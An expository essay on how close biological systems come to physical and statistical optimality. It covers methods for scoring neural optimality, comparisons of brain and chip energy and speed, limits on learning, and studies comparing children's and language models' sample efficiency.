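Even sound individual results mislead if people remember only the striking ones. If just 1% of 10,000 traits were near a physical limit, there would still be 100 impressive examples, enough to fill a textbook. Chemotaxis was on the usual list of near-optimal designs for decades before anyone measured how much information the cell gets. Famous failures are a selected sample too. People cite the laryngeal nerve because its route is so strange, and hardly anyone mentions the many nerves that take a sensible one.

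Surveys of whole classes avoid much of this. The enzyme survey found a median far below the diffusion limit, which we couldn't have learned from triose phosphate isomerase alone. A survey can also support optimality. Barlow examined insects in a Cambridge museum and found that facet width rises with the square root of head size, as the calculation for the best compound eye predicts. This is much better evidence than a match in one species of bee. The rule should fail for insects that fly in dim light or turn very fast, because other factors then limit what they see, and Bialek says it broadly does.

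Traits in general are much harder to survey than enzymes, because biologists have no list of traits from which to draw a fair sample, and the chin shows how hard it would be to write one. Orzack and Sober also exclude molecular traits from their definition of adaptationism, because many adaptationists already concede that these may not be optimal. The enzyme survey therefore counts against the view that evolution optimizes everything, but not against adaptationism about eyes and behaviour.

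### Estimating how optimal a system is

Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, estimate how optimal a system is rather than asking whether it is optimal. They compare the real system with random versions of itself.

A simple case shows the logic. Imagine an organ with one adjustable feature, $\theta$, which development could set anywhere from −1 to 1, and suppose its performance is $U=1-\theta^2$. The best possible performance is 1, and random settings average two-thirds. A biologist measures $\theta=0.3$, which gives a performance of 0.91. This sounds impressive, but 30% of random settings do at least as well. On a scale where the random average scores 0 and the best setting scores 1, the organ gets

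$$\tilde U=\frac{U-U_{\text{random}}}{U_{\max}-U_{\text{random}}}=\frac{0.91-0.67}{1-0.67}\approx0.73.$$

Now suppose that ten species evolved the organ independently, that all ten settings lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and that their average performance is 0.97 and their average score 0.91. Ten random settings would all fall in that range about six times in a million ($0.3^{10}$), so something has favoured good settings.

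To measure how strongly the settings favour performance, the method assumes that the probability of a setting rises exponentially with its performance:

$$p(\theta)\propto e^{\beta U(\theta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, every setting is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, settings cluster more tightly around the best one. The ten species imply a $\beta$ of about 17.

Młynarski and colleagues applied this to 250 receptive fields from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, using Olshausen and Field's sparse code as the goal. They compared each field with a million random ones, and 204 of the 250 scored higher than 95% of the random fields. The average score was 0.69, but one group of 135 cells scored 0.94, another of 95 scored 0.52, and the last 20 scored about 0. Showing only fields from the first group would have made the cortex look almost perfectly sparse. Because a population may work best with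 a mixture of cells, the researchers present this as a demonstration of the method, not a final verdict on the cortex.

The method can also rule out a goal. In a test on 117 ganglion cells from rat retinas, the cells scored 0.85 on the candidate goal of signaling only the difference between the current light and what earlier light predicted. They did worse than random settings on another goal, transmitting as much information as possible about the light at each moment.

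Researchers who studied the worm *C. elegans* warn that the more freely a researcher can adjust the goal, the easier it is to claim optimality. In their study, the positions of 126 neurons scored above 90% for keeping connections to muscles short. But they also used the worm's own layout to estimate how steeply the penalty for a connection rises with its length, which makes a high score easier to get.

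The range of alternatives matters just as much. If development could have set $\theta$ anywhere from −10 to 10 in the simple case, only 3% of random settings would match the first organ, and its score would rise from 0.73 to above 0.99 with no change to the organ. A score of 1 means only that no setting in the chosen range is better, and even the best setting in that range could be far below the physical limit.

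Researchers have since used the idea for other purposes. *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* had already shown in simulations that assuming a neuron performs well to some degree helps to recover its receptive field from limited data. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, a review of how animals see movement, mentions this use and recommends optimization for making sense of large recordings. In 2025, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues used the same exponential formula to study how much the parts of a system can vary while its performance stays near the best.

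In models of biological systems, the parts can often vary a great deal with little effect on performance. In a simulated network of 100 neurons, performance was about 100,000 times more sensitive to some combinations of connection strengths than to others, so many connections could change together with almost no effect. Models of a fly embryo and of a nerve circuit in crabs also had many combinations of parameters that could change without harming performance. Differences between individuals in their synapses or proteins are therefore poor evidence against optimality. Orzack and Sober's demand that individuals match one another makes sense for what an animal does, such as how often a wasp digs, but not for the parts that produce the behaviour.

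## Neurons compared with electronic hardware

How good the brain's hardware looks also depends on the choice of constraints. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum possible energy, while Cannell estimates that it is within a factor of ten of the minimum, largely because they have different limits in mind. But both agree that neurons are far slower than transistors.

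### Speed, timing and reliability

The signal speeds in the table mostly follow *Brain Efficiency*. The peak firing rates come from Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), and the average rate is the one *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses for the human brain. Most of the other values are rough textbook figures.

| Quantity | Neurons | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | about 0.3 to 100 m/s | up to about 150 million m/s |
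| Average rate | 0.7 spikes per second | – |
| Peak rate | about 200 spikes per second, 1,000 in rare types | 1 to 2 billion cycles per second |
| Scatter in timing | usually 0.1 to several milliseconds | a few picoseconds |
| Failures | more than half of signals at many cortical synapses | about one hardware fault in $10^{23}$ operations |

In 2024 Meta reported 220 failures of processors or their memory while 16,384 Nvidia chips trained its Llama 3 model for 54 days. That is a failure rate of one per chip in about 11 years of continuous work, not counting undetected errors.

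Many synapses in the cortex, by contrast, release no neurotransmitter for most of the spikes that reach them. Neurons cope by adding up many inputs. If $N$ synapses receive a spike together, and each responds independently with probability $p$, the relative scatter in the total is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

When $p$ is 0.3, the scatter is 15% for 100 synapses and 1.5% for 10,000. A neuron in the brain's cognitive areas has about 10,000 inputs, according to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026). Evolution can also produce reliable synapses, such as those that make muscles contract, which almost never fail.

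Slow neurons limit how many steps the brain can take in sequence. A person recognises a familiar face in well under a second, which leaves time for perhaps 100 spikes one after another. A chip could complete several hundred million cycles in that time. Yudkowsky points out that a fast processor can simulate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations need the result of each step before the next can begin.

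### Why axons are slow

A signal in a metal wire travels as a wave in the electric field around the metal, and no electron has to travel the whole length of the wire. An *axon*, the long fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, is a tube of salty fluid inside a thin membrane. During a spike, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in. Some of the charge spreads along the tube and raises the voltage of the next stretch, until the channels there open too.

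The membrane stores charge, so its voltage takes time to change. Suppose the axon has radius $r$, the fluid has resistivity $\rho$ and the membrane has capacitance $C$ per unit area. A stretch of length $x$ has a resistance of $\rho x/(\pi r^2)$ and a capacitance of $2\pi r x C$. Charging it takes roughly the product of the two:

$$t\approx\frac{2\rho C x^2}{r}.$$

If $t$ is also the time the channels need to open, the signal advances by $x$ in each interval $t$, and its speed is

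$$v=\frac{x}{t}\approx\sqrt{\frac{r}{2\rho C t}}.$$

With typical values for a mammal (1 ohm-metre, 0.01 farads per square metre and a tenth of a millisecond), an axon half a micrometre wide should carry spikes at about 0.35 metres per second, which is about right for thin axons in the cortex. The squid's giant axon is half a millimetre wide and contains saltier fluid, with about a third of the resistivity. The formula predicts a speed of 19 metres per second for this axon, and the measured speed is about 20.

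A bare axon must be four times as wide to conduct signals twice as fast, which gives it sixteen times the volume and four times as much membrane to charge. To conduct at 100 metres per second, a bare mammalian axon would have to be about 4 centimetres wide.

Vertebrates overcome this with *myelin*, a fatty wrapping that lowers the membrane's capacitance and reduces leaks. The axon then has to produce a spike only at short gaps in the wrapping. Speed grows in proportion to width, by about 6 metres per second for each micrometre, so 100 metres per second takes an axon only 17 micrometres wide. But that axon takes up more than a thousand times as much space as an axon 0.5 micrometres wide, and a skull has no room for billions of them.

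The main drawback of higher firing rates is that they use more energy. After each spike, pumps powered by ATP push the sodium back out, and the synapses recycle their neurotransmitter. If half of the brain's 20 watts powers spikes and the activity they trigger, that half would grow to about 2,900 watts if every neuron fired 200 times per second instead of 0.7. An electric kettle uses about as much. Chiel and colleagues also note that the need to save energy favours low firing rates. Cannell argues that a slow machine with a huge memory is a better use of 10 watts than a fast one with a small memory. This is a reasonable case that slow neurons are the best design when power is limited, but an engineer with a bigger power supply doesn't face the same constraint.

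### Microsecond timing in barn owls

A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness, partly by comparing when a sound reaches each ear. If the ears are about 5 centimetres apart, moving the source by one degree from straight ahead changes the difference in arrival time by

$$\frac{0.05\times\sin 1^\circ}{340}\approx2.6\text{ microseconds},$$

where 340 metres per second is the speed of sound. Owls can distinguish directions about 3 degrees apart, so they must detect differences of about 8 microseconds. A single spike lasts about a hundred times longer.

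Around 1990, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi worked out how the owl measures the difference between a sound's arrival times at its two ears. Axons from the two ears enter a part of the brainstem from opposite sides and pass a row of neurons, each of which responds most when spikes from both ears arrive together. The position of the most active neuron indicates the time difference. Spikes travel along these axons at about 4 metres per second, so 40 micrometres of axon delays a spike by 10 microseconds. Slow conduction is useful here, because a wire would have to be about 1.5 kilometres long to produce the same delay.

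The timing of individual spikes in the owl's auditory nerve varies by about 30 microseconds. Averaging 100 spikes reduces the variation to about 3 microseconds. The owl gets its precision from specialised neurons and from averaging many spikes. Ordinary electronics can measure time differences thousands of times smaller.

### The energy of one operation

Energy per operation is power divided by the number of operations per second. The brain's power is fairly certain, at about 20 watts, but its number of operations per second depends on what we count as an operation. Chiel and colleagues mention a proposal for a "BioFlop", a biological equivalent of the computer's arithmetic operation, but say its value may be hard to determine because the brain's signals are partly analog.

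The table uses several possible counts. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the average firing rate by the number of synapses, which he puts between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$. Yudkowsky's essay also cites two older estimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his on the computing done by the retina, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's is much higher. The last row is for Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 accelerator with an advertised peak of 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and a reported power draw of about 2 kilowatts. In the peak figure, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

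| What counts as one operation | Number per second | Joules each | Multiple of the Landauer limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spike | $6\times10^{10}$ | $3\times10^{-10}$ | $10^{11}$ |
| A calculation (Moravec) | $10^{13}$ | $2\times10^{-12}$ | $7\times10^{8}$ |
| A spike reaching a synapse | $7\times10^{13}$ to $7\times10^{14}$ | $3\times10^{-14}$ to $3\times10^{-13}$ | $10^7$ to $10^8$ |
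| A calculation (Kurzweil) | $2\times10^{16}$ | $10^{-15}$ | $3\times10^{5}$ |
| A multiply-and-add on Rubin | $2.5\times10^{16}$ | $8\times10^{-14}$ | $3\times10^{7}$ |

At 20 watts, the brain is 300,000 times more efficient by Kurzweil's count than if we count only spikes. If a spike reaching a synapse is worth one multiply-and-add, Rubin is about as efficient as the brain. Most of the 170 accelerators in the survey that Olin-Ammentorp used were less efficient than even the low end of his range for the brain, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it.

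Peak figures overstate the chip's efficiency, however, because they leave out much of the energy needed to fetch data from memory. A synapse stores its own strength, about 4.7 bits by one estimate, so the brain holds 59 to 590 terabytes where it uses them. The largest memory in the survey was 288 gigabytes. Cannell calculates that moving $10^{15}$ bits across the 3 centimetres between a chip and its memory takes about 3 kilojoules. Doing so 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts.

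AI companies reduce this problem by *batching*, which means loading part of a model once and using it for many customers' requests. With batching, language models use less energy per word than people do, but without it this advantage shrinks or disappears. Olin-Ammentorp's figure for a person is 20 watts divided by 200 spoken words per minute, or 6 joules per word. This attributes all of the brain's energy use to speech, although the brain is also seeing, hearing and running the body.

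### Half a million or ten

Yudkowsky attributes the brain's inefficiency to the thousands of ions that neurons must pump back across each stretch of membrane after a spike. He doesn't show how he reached his figure of half a million, but a simple count gives a similar one. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, LessWrong user DaemonicSigil points out that multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding them erases at most 16 bits. The Landauer minimum for this is about $5\times10^{-20}$ joules. If each spike reaching a synapse does the work of one such multiplication, the brain uses roughly 600,000 to 6 million times the minimum energy.

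Yudkowsky's contrast with ATP synthase is less convincing. The enzyme's efficiency is the share of energy it passes on, but a computation doesn't have to store any energy, so the two percentages measure different things. The pumps in a neuron's membrane do well by the enzyme's standard. At typical concentrations, moving three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in stores about 17 $kT$ of the roughly 20 $kT$ available from one ATP molecule. If neurons waste energy, they do so by moving so many ions for each signal.

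Cannell's reply, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), objects that a synapse performs an analog multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch, and that Yudkowsky ignores the wiring. His estimate for the wiring, in *Brain Efficiency*, treats a wire as a chain of pieces about a nanometre long. Each piece has to pass the bit on reliably, and for this he allows up to 1 electronvolt, or about 40 $kT$. That is about $10^{-19}$ joules per bit per nanometre. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring, which he assumes carries 10 bits per second on average, so the wiring needs at least

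$$10^{18}\times10\times10^{-19}=1\text{ watt}.$$

Cannell adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, assuming that an 8-bit analog multiplication takes about 100,000 charged particles. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, five to nine times the combined minimum.

The energy a single spike uses is surprisingly close to Cannell's minimum. Changing the voltage of a millimetre of thin axon by a tenth of a volt takes about 10 million sodium ions, and pumping them out again takes about $3\times10^{-13}$ joules. Cannell's minimum for that distance is $10^{-13}$ joules per bit, so a spike that carries two bits uses about 1.5 times the minimum.

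Cannell's total is more sensitive to its assumptions. If neurons average 0.7 spikes per second and each spike carries about two bits, as in the fly neuron H1, the wiring carries 1.4 bits per second instead of 10. At that rate, and with the usual figure of 20 watts, the brain would be roughly 20 to 80 times above Cannell's floor.

### Does reliability have to cost 40 kT?

DaemonicSigil disputes the floor itself, beginning with reliability. A stored bit needs an energy barrier to protect it from random molecular motion. If the barrier has height $E$, heat flips the bit with a probability of about $e^{-E/kT}$, so an error rate of $p$ requires

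$$E\approx kT\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

A chip that switches $10^{19}$ bits per second and makes one error a month needs an $E$ of about 58 $kT$, more than 80 times the Landauer limit. (Cannell expects about two errors a month from a chip that uses 1 electronvolt per bit, but this formula gives more than 100 per second.)

DaemonicSigil accepts that the barrier has to be high but disputes that its energy has to end up as heat. A device could lower the barrier, reset the bit and raise the barrier again while recovering most of the energy, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes. Mike Frank, a computer scientist whose work Cannell had cited for the higher figure, commented on DaemonicSigil's follow-up post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. He explained that his figure was for conventional circuits, which discard the signal's energy. More elaborate methods can get closer to $kT\ln2$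 in theory, but they generally take longer, and the equipment that controls them may itself use a lot of energy.

Published work on erasing bits partly supports both sides. Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Refining Landauer’s Stack*, found that reliable erasure takes far more energy than Landauer's minimum if the control sequence is the same forwards and backwards. Other sequences can avoid using this extra energy. *Designing the Optimal Bit* (2017) points out that chips and cells both have to work quickly, which rules out the very slow changes needed to reach the minimum. So 40 $kT$ is not a universal physical minimum, but a fast and practical device may still need much more than $kT\ln2$.

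### Does moving a bit have to cost energy?

Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replies on engineering grounds that light signals need components too bulky for short connections and that superconducting wires are impractical.

Steven Byrnes objected to Cannell's picture of a wire as a chain of separate bits. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost everywhere at once, so no piece has to copy a bit from its neighbour and erase its own.

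Another commenter, spxtr, tested the floor on a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt of signal going in, about 0.91 watts turn into heat along the way, and the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. That is

$$\frac{0.91}{1.6\times10^{11}\times10^5}\approx6\times10^{-17}\text{ joules per bit per millimetre},$$

nearly 200 times less than the lowest value Cannell allows. This disproves his floor as a law for all wires. But the cable is more than 2 centimetres thick, and thin wires have much higher resistance, so the example doesn't show that anyone could wire a brain-sized computer this cheaply.

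Cannell has since agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning computers that discard the energy of their signals, as today's chips do. With that qualification, he and Yudkowsky could both be roughly right, because the brain could be close to the best conventional computer of its size and still be a million times above the Landauer limit. Two physicists interviewed in 2020 differed in a similar way. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*). David Wolpert took the brain's huge energy use as a reason to presume that evolution had made it very efficient (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*).

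### The prize for checking Cannell's claims

In April 2023 a LessWrong user who was then sympathetic to Cannell posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He had found DaemonicSigil's first post unconvincing because he thought it fell back on the weaker claim that exotic computers might beat Cannell's limits. The contest drew more than 100 comments. In July, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named four winners, DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who each received $150. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

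By then the organiser had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view and thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid, though he still found many of his points about design trade-offs sensible. The organiser described himself as a layman and gave the prizes for new and substantial technical arguments, so the result isn't an expert verdict. It also doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's figure of half a million, because the contest wasn't about that.

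A comment on the award post adds that the computation needed to simulate a brain may differ from the computation the brain performs. An exact simulation of a synapse might take an 8-bit multiplication even if the brain could think just as well with something simpler. Whichever energy estimate is right, it applies to the brain's hardware, not its learning algorithm.

### Scores for speed and energy

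| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| **Speed** | |
| Signal speed, fastest axons and wires | wires ahead by about 1 million |
| Peak rate, fastest neurons and chips | chips ahead by 1 to 2 million |
| **Energy** | |
| Spike at a synapse and multiply-and-add on a 2026 chip | roughly level, before the chip fetches data from memory |
| Brain and the Landauer minimum for 16 bits | headroom of about 600,000 to 6 million |
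| Brain and Cannell's floor for conventional computers | headroom of about 5 to 80, if the floor is real |

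## What a limit on learning would look like

The best result a learner can achieve depends on the task and on the learner's starting assumptions, data, memory and available computation. Physics doesn't set a limit on learning the way it does on light detection, where a rod can't count more photons than reach it, whatever the animal is looking at.

A useful limit on how few games a learner needs to learn chess would have to specify how much memory and computation the learner has. The rules determine the best move in every position, so a computer with unlimited time and memory could work out perfect play without seeing a single game. Real players need many games because their memory and computation are limited.

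### No free lunch

A learner also needs assumptions. Suppose eight berries each have a different combination of three yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule makes each berry safe or poisonous. There are $2^8=256$ possible rules. After a learner finds out about six berries, four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other two. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, every method of guessing those two labels would be right half the time on average, the same as tossing a coin. This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, under which no algorithm can do well on all problems without strong assumptions.

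The no free lunch theorems allow some learners to be much better than others in the real world, where some rules are much likelier than others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) measures how structured data is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Fewer than one in 1,000 of all possible bit sequences of a given length have a program more than 10 bits shorter than themselves, but photographs and text usually compress far more than that. The paper argues that a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from such data, and that neural networks suit the problems people care about. The theorems give no reason to think that the brain is the best learner in our world.

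### How far a learner is from the ideal

If we know how likely each possible state of the world is, we can define the best learner for that situation. This learner, called the *Bayesian ideal learner*, starts with those probabilities and uses the rules of probability to revise them after each observation.

Imagine a drawer of coins in which every chance of heads, from 0 to 100%, is equally common. Someone picks a coin, flips it $n$ times and gets $k$ heads. The ideal estimate of its chance of heads and the average squared error of that estimate are

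$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{6(n+2)}.$$

A simpler learner takes the share of heads so far, $k/n$, as its estimate and has an average squared error of $1/(6n)$. It always needs two more flips than the ideal learner to reach the same average error.

Another simple learner uses the *delta rule*, which is common in models of animal learning. It keeps a running estimate $p$ and moves it part of the way towards each outcome $x$, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

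$$p_{\text{new}}=p+\alpha(x-p).$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the *learning rate*. The table gives each learner's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) in percentage points. The delta-rule learner starts at 50% and has a learning rate of 0.1.

| Flips | Ideal learner | Share of heads | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 41 | 26 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 12.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 9.4 |
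| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 9.4 |

The delta-rule learner stops improving because each new flip still moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the result. However long it goes on, it does no better than the ideal learner does after 17 flips. But if the coin's bias changed from time to time, a fixed learning rate would help, because old flips would be misleading.

The ideal learner also depends on which coins are in the drawer. If every coin had a chance of heads between 45 and 55%, someone who knew this could guess 50% without flipping anything. The learner that was ideal for the original drawer would need about 300 flips to guess as accurately using the same method as before.

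For most of what brains learn, nobody knows the probabilities needed to work out what an ideal learner would do. For a first language, we would need the probability of every language and every situation a child might have met. The calculation also quickly becomes too large for any brain, since 100 yes-or-no unknowns have about $10^{30}$ combinations.

### Universal induction, sample bounds and heat

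In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that doesn't need to know in advance how its data are generated. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the shortest program that computes the true probabilities of a sequence of bits is $K$ bits long, the squared errors of Solomonoff's predictions add up to at most about $0.35K$ on average, even if the sequence never ends. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* cites such universal learners as a reason to doubt the broader message of the no-free-lunch theorems.

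No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever produce an output. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and the choice of language can make a large difference to the method's predictions when data are scarce. Every brain and machine must fall short of Solomonoff's learner, and we can't calculate by how much.

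Statistical lower bounds set the minimum amount of data that any learner needs. The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit, so finding the right rule among $M$ equally likely ones takes at least $\log_2 M$ answers on average, or about 20 for a million rules. Random variation raises the minimum. For example, an unbiased estimate of a roughly fair coin's chance of heads takes about 2,500 flips to reach a typical error of one percentage point. These bounds apply to brains too, but only after someone has listed the possibilities, and nobody knows how many grammars a child's brain could consider.

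Thermodynamics limits learning in another way. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, modelled a neuron that has to learn when to fire. It sees a set of input patterns, each with a correct response, and adjusts the strengths of its connections. They proved that the information it learns, $I$, can't exceed the heat the connections release, $\Delta Q$, plus the rise in their entropy, $\Delta S$. (Entropy here measures how uncertain the connection strengths are, and the formula uses units that make all three quantities comparable.) This gives learning an efficiency:

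$$\eta=\frac{I}{\Delta S+\Delta Q}\le1.$$

An efficient neuron has to change its connections enough to store the answers but slowly enough to release little heat. Goldt and Seifert tested *Hebbian learning*, which strengthens the connection between neurons that fire together. With many patterns, its efficiency stayed below 1 even when the changes were infinitely slow. Hebbian learning also wastes some of the information in its examples. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) extended the bound to a network that applies what it has learned to new inputs.

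This bound is much too weak to test the brain. Its minimum per bit is $kT\ln2$, the same as Landauer's. By the highest estimate in the last section, the brain's synapses hold 590 terabytes. Learning that much would take at least 14 millionths of a joule, and the brain uses that much energy in less than a microsecond. The bound also limits heat, not the amount of experience a learner needs, so a learner could have an efficiency of 1 and still need a million lessons.

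### People against an ideal observer

When experimenters design a task themselves, they can calculate what an ideal learner would do. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between blue and green. Each time, the screen showed how many points each colour was worth if it was correct. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, and which colour that was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the subjects did the volatile phase first.

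Recent outcomes should count for more when the odds keep changing, so a good learner should have a higher learning rate in the volatile phase. The team built a Bayesian learner that estimated the odds, how quickly they changed and whether that speed was changing. They then fitted the delta rule to the people's choices and to the Bayesian learner's. People learned faster in the volatile phase, and in both phases the Bayesian learner's rate was within one standard error of their average.

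In supplementary results from Behrens and colleagues, the Bayesian learner predicted 87% of people's choices, and delta-rule models 85 to 86%. The difference is small, but the researchers had fitted the delta-rule models' learning rates to the data and hadn't adjusted how the Bayesian learner learned.

Later experiments also found that people learn faster in volatile conditions. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, people adjusted their learning rates separately for wins and losses, depending on which were more volatile. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports average learning rates of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. The rates rise as they should, but 0.39 seems high for a situation that never changes. A learner with that rate would never estimate a coin's fixed bias better than the ideal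 learner does after about two flips. People may expect conditions to change, which is sensible outside a laboratory.

The ideal learner also has to tell volatility from noise. If outcomes vary widely around a stable average, a surprising outcome is weak evidence of change, and the learning rate should fall. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* compared people with an ideal observer that tracked both volatility and noise, and found them insensitive to noise. It proposes that people respond rationally to rough estimates of uncertainty. That may be right, but it holds people to an easier standard than the ideal observer.

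The 2007 match was also between averages, and individual learning rates varied, so it doesn't meet Orzack and Sober's demand for data on individuals. The task was simple, with two options and one set of odds to track, so we can infer little from a good score about how efficiently people learn a language or a trade.

### A nearly full Purkinje cell

Other researchers have compared a neuron's memory with a theoretical maximum. Purkinje cells are large neurons in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Each receives about 150,000 inputs from smaller neurons called granule cells. In *Optimal Information Storage and the Distribution of Synaptic Weights*, Brunel, Hakim and colleagues (2004) treated the Purkinje cell as a *perceptron*, a simple model neuron that fires when the combined strength of its active inputs passes a threshold. They calculated how many random links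 between an input pattern and a response (firing or staying silent) it could store with a safety margin for noise.

In a perceptron that stores as much as it can, more than half of the synapses are silent, meaning they have no effect on the cell. Whenever the cell fires by mistake, learning weakens the synapses that were active. Their strength can't fall below zero, so many of them end up at zero.

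Earlier measurements had suggested that about 80% of the synapses between granule cells and Purkinje cells produce no detectable response. Brunel and colleagues fitted their model to these data and to the strengths of the working synapses. In the best fit, the Purkinje cell stored 97% of the maximum, with an error of about 3 percentage points. They estimated that the cell could learn up to 40,000 associations, or 5 kilobytes.

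The team inferred the 97%, which suggests a cell near a physical limit, from the spread of synaptic strengths. Nobody counted the cell's memories. *Energy Efficient Sparse Connectivity from Imbalanced Synaptic Plasticity Rules* shows that the learning algorithm and the threshold also help to shape that spread. In one of the paper's solutions, about half the synapses had zero strength however little the neuron had stored, so silent synapses alone don't prove that a cell is full.

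The maximum also depends on the task. Brunel and colleagues assumed that the associations were unrelated, but successive moments of a real movement resemble one another. *Storage of Correlated Patterns in Standard and Bistable Purkinje Cell Models* found that the maximum rises when both inputs and outputs are correlated, and grows without limit as the correlations approach 1. For signals that vary continuously, Ingrosso (2020) calculated a capacity of 0.5 for any mix of excitatory and inhibitory synapses in *Optimal learning with excitatory and inhibitory synapses*. The best arrangement again included silent synapses.

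The 40,000 associations come to about 0.27 per synapse. By a standard result, a perceptron that can use negative strengths and needs no margin for noise can store two random associations per input, about seven times as many. The Purkinje cell could therefore store nearly as much as its constraints allow and still store much less than a device with fewer constraints.

Even if a cell stored as much as it could, that wouldn't show that the brain learns efficiently. The maximum doesn't depend on which learning rule reaches it, so the cell could have filled its memory after a few lessons or after millions.

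### Learning language from as many words as a child hears

Without a usable limit, we can use the engineered benchmark instead and compare people with machines that learn. Language is the best-studied case. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Current large language models typically train on trillions of words, and one trillion is 20,000 times what the child has heard.

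BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what language models can learn from much less text than usual. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, limit this year's two standard tracks to 10 million and 100 million words. One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

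The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their combined answers score 96%. The gap is wider on constructions that are rare in what children hear. To turn "the boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, a speaker must move "can" to the front rather than the first verb, "is". GPT-2, an older type of model, scored barely above chance on such questions with every training text of under 100 million words in the review.

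Progress has been slow since then. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best new entry in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 of the best version of GPT-BERT. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat GPT-BERT by one point. Some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, but all fell short of people on a broader test of language understanding.

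Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the latest scores in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, using the public leaderboard for models trained on 10 million words, as it stood on 8 September 2026. Their model led with an average of 42.25 over nine measures, and the best entry from another team averaged 41.80. They credit an automated research system, Qiushi Engine, with developing the model. Ten leading entries scored 67 to 73% on BLiMP, below GPT-BERT's 81%, although GPT-BERT competed before the organisers limited how often a model could reread its text. The same ten scored 36 to 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5%.

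Comparing word counts alone is unfair because models may read their text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. A child also sees what people are talking about and notices their gestures. The kind of text seems to matter less for models, since GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score from 4.3 million words of conversation with children as from 4.3 million words of Wikipedia.

Children may also start with better assumptions. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they couldn't learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with constraints on which grammars are possible. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither prove nor refute this. If Chomsky is right, a child is like the person who knows that every coin in the drawer is nearly fair. Such a learner needs little data, largely because of what it knew at the start.

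### Sample efficiency and final ability

On present evidence, children need fewer words than language models to master grammar, but a model trained on trillions of words can write about more subjects, in more languages, than any person. One learner can therefore have better sample efficiency than another but lower final ability. With the nearly fair coins, someone who always guesses 50% does better for about the first 300 flips than the learner who expects any bias. After that, the guesser does worse, because the other learner keeps improving.

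Which result matters depends on how hard data is to get. A computer can play millions of games of chess against itself, so a learner that needs far more games than a person does can still become the best player in the world. Sample efficiency matters much more when each example requires a month-long experiment or damages a robot.

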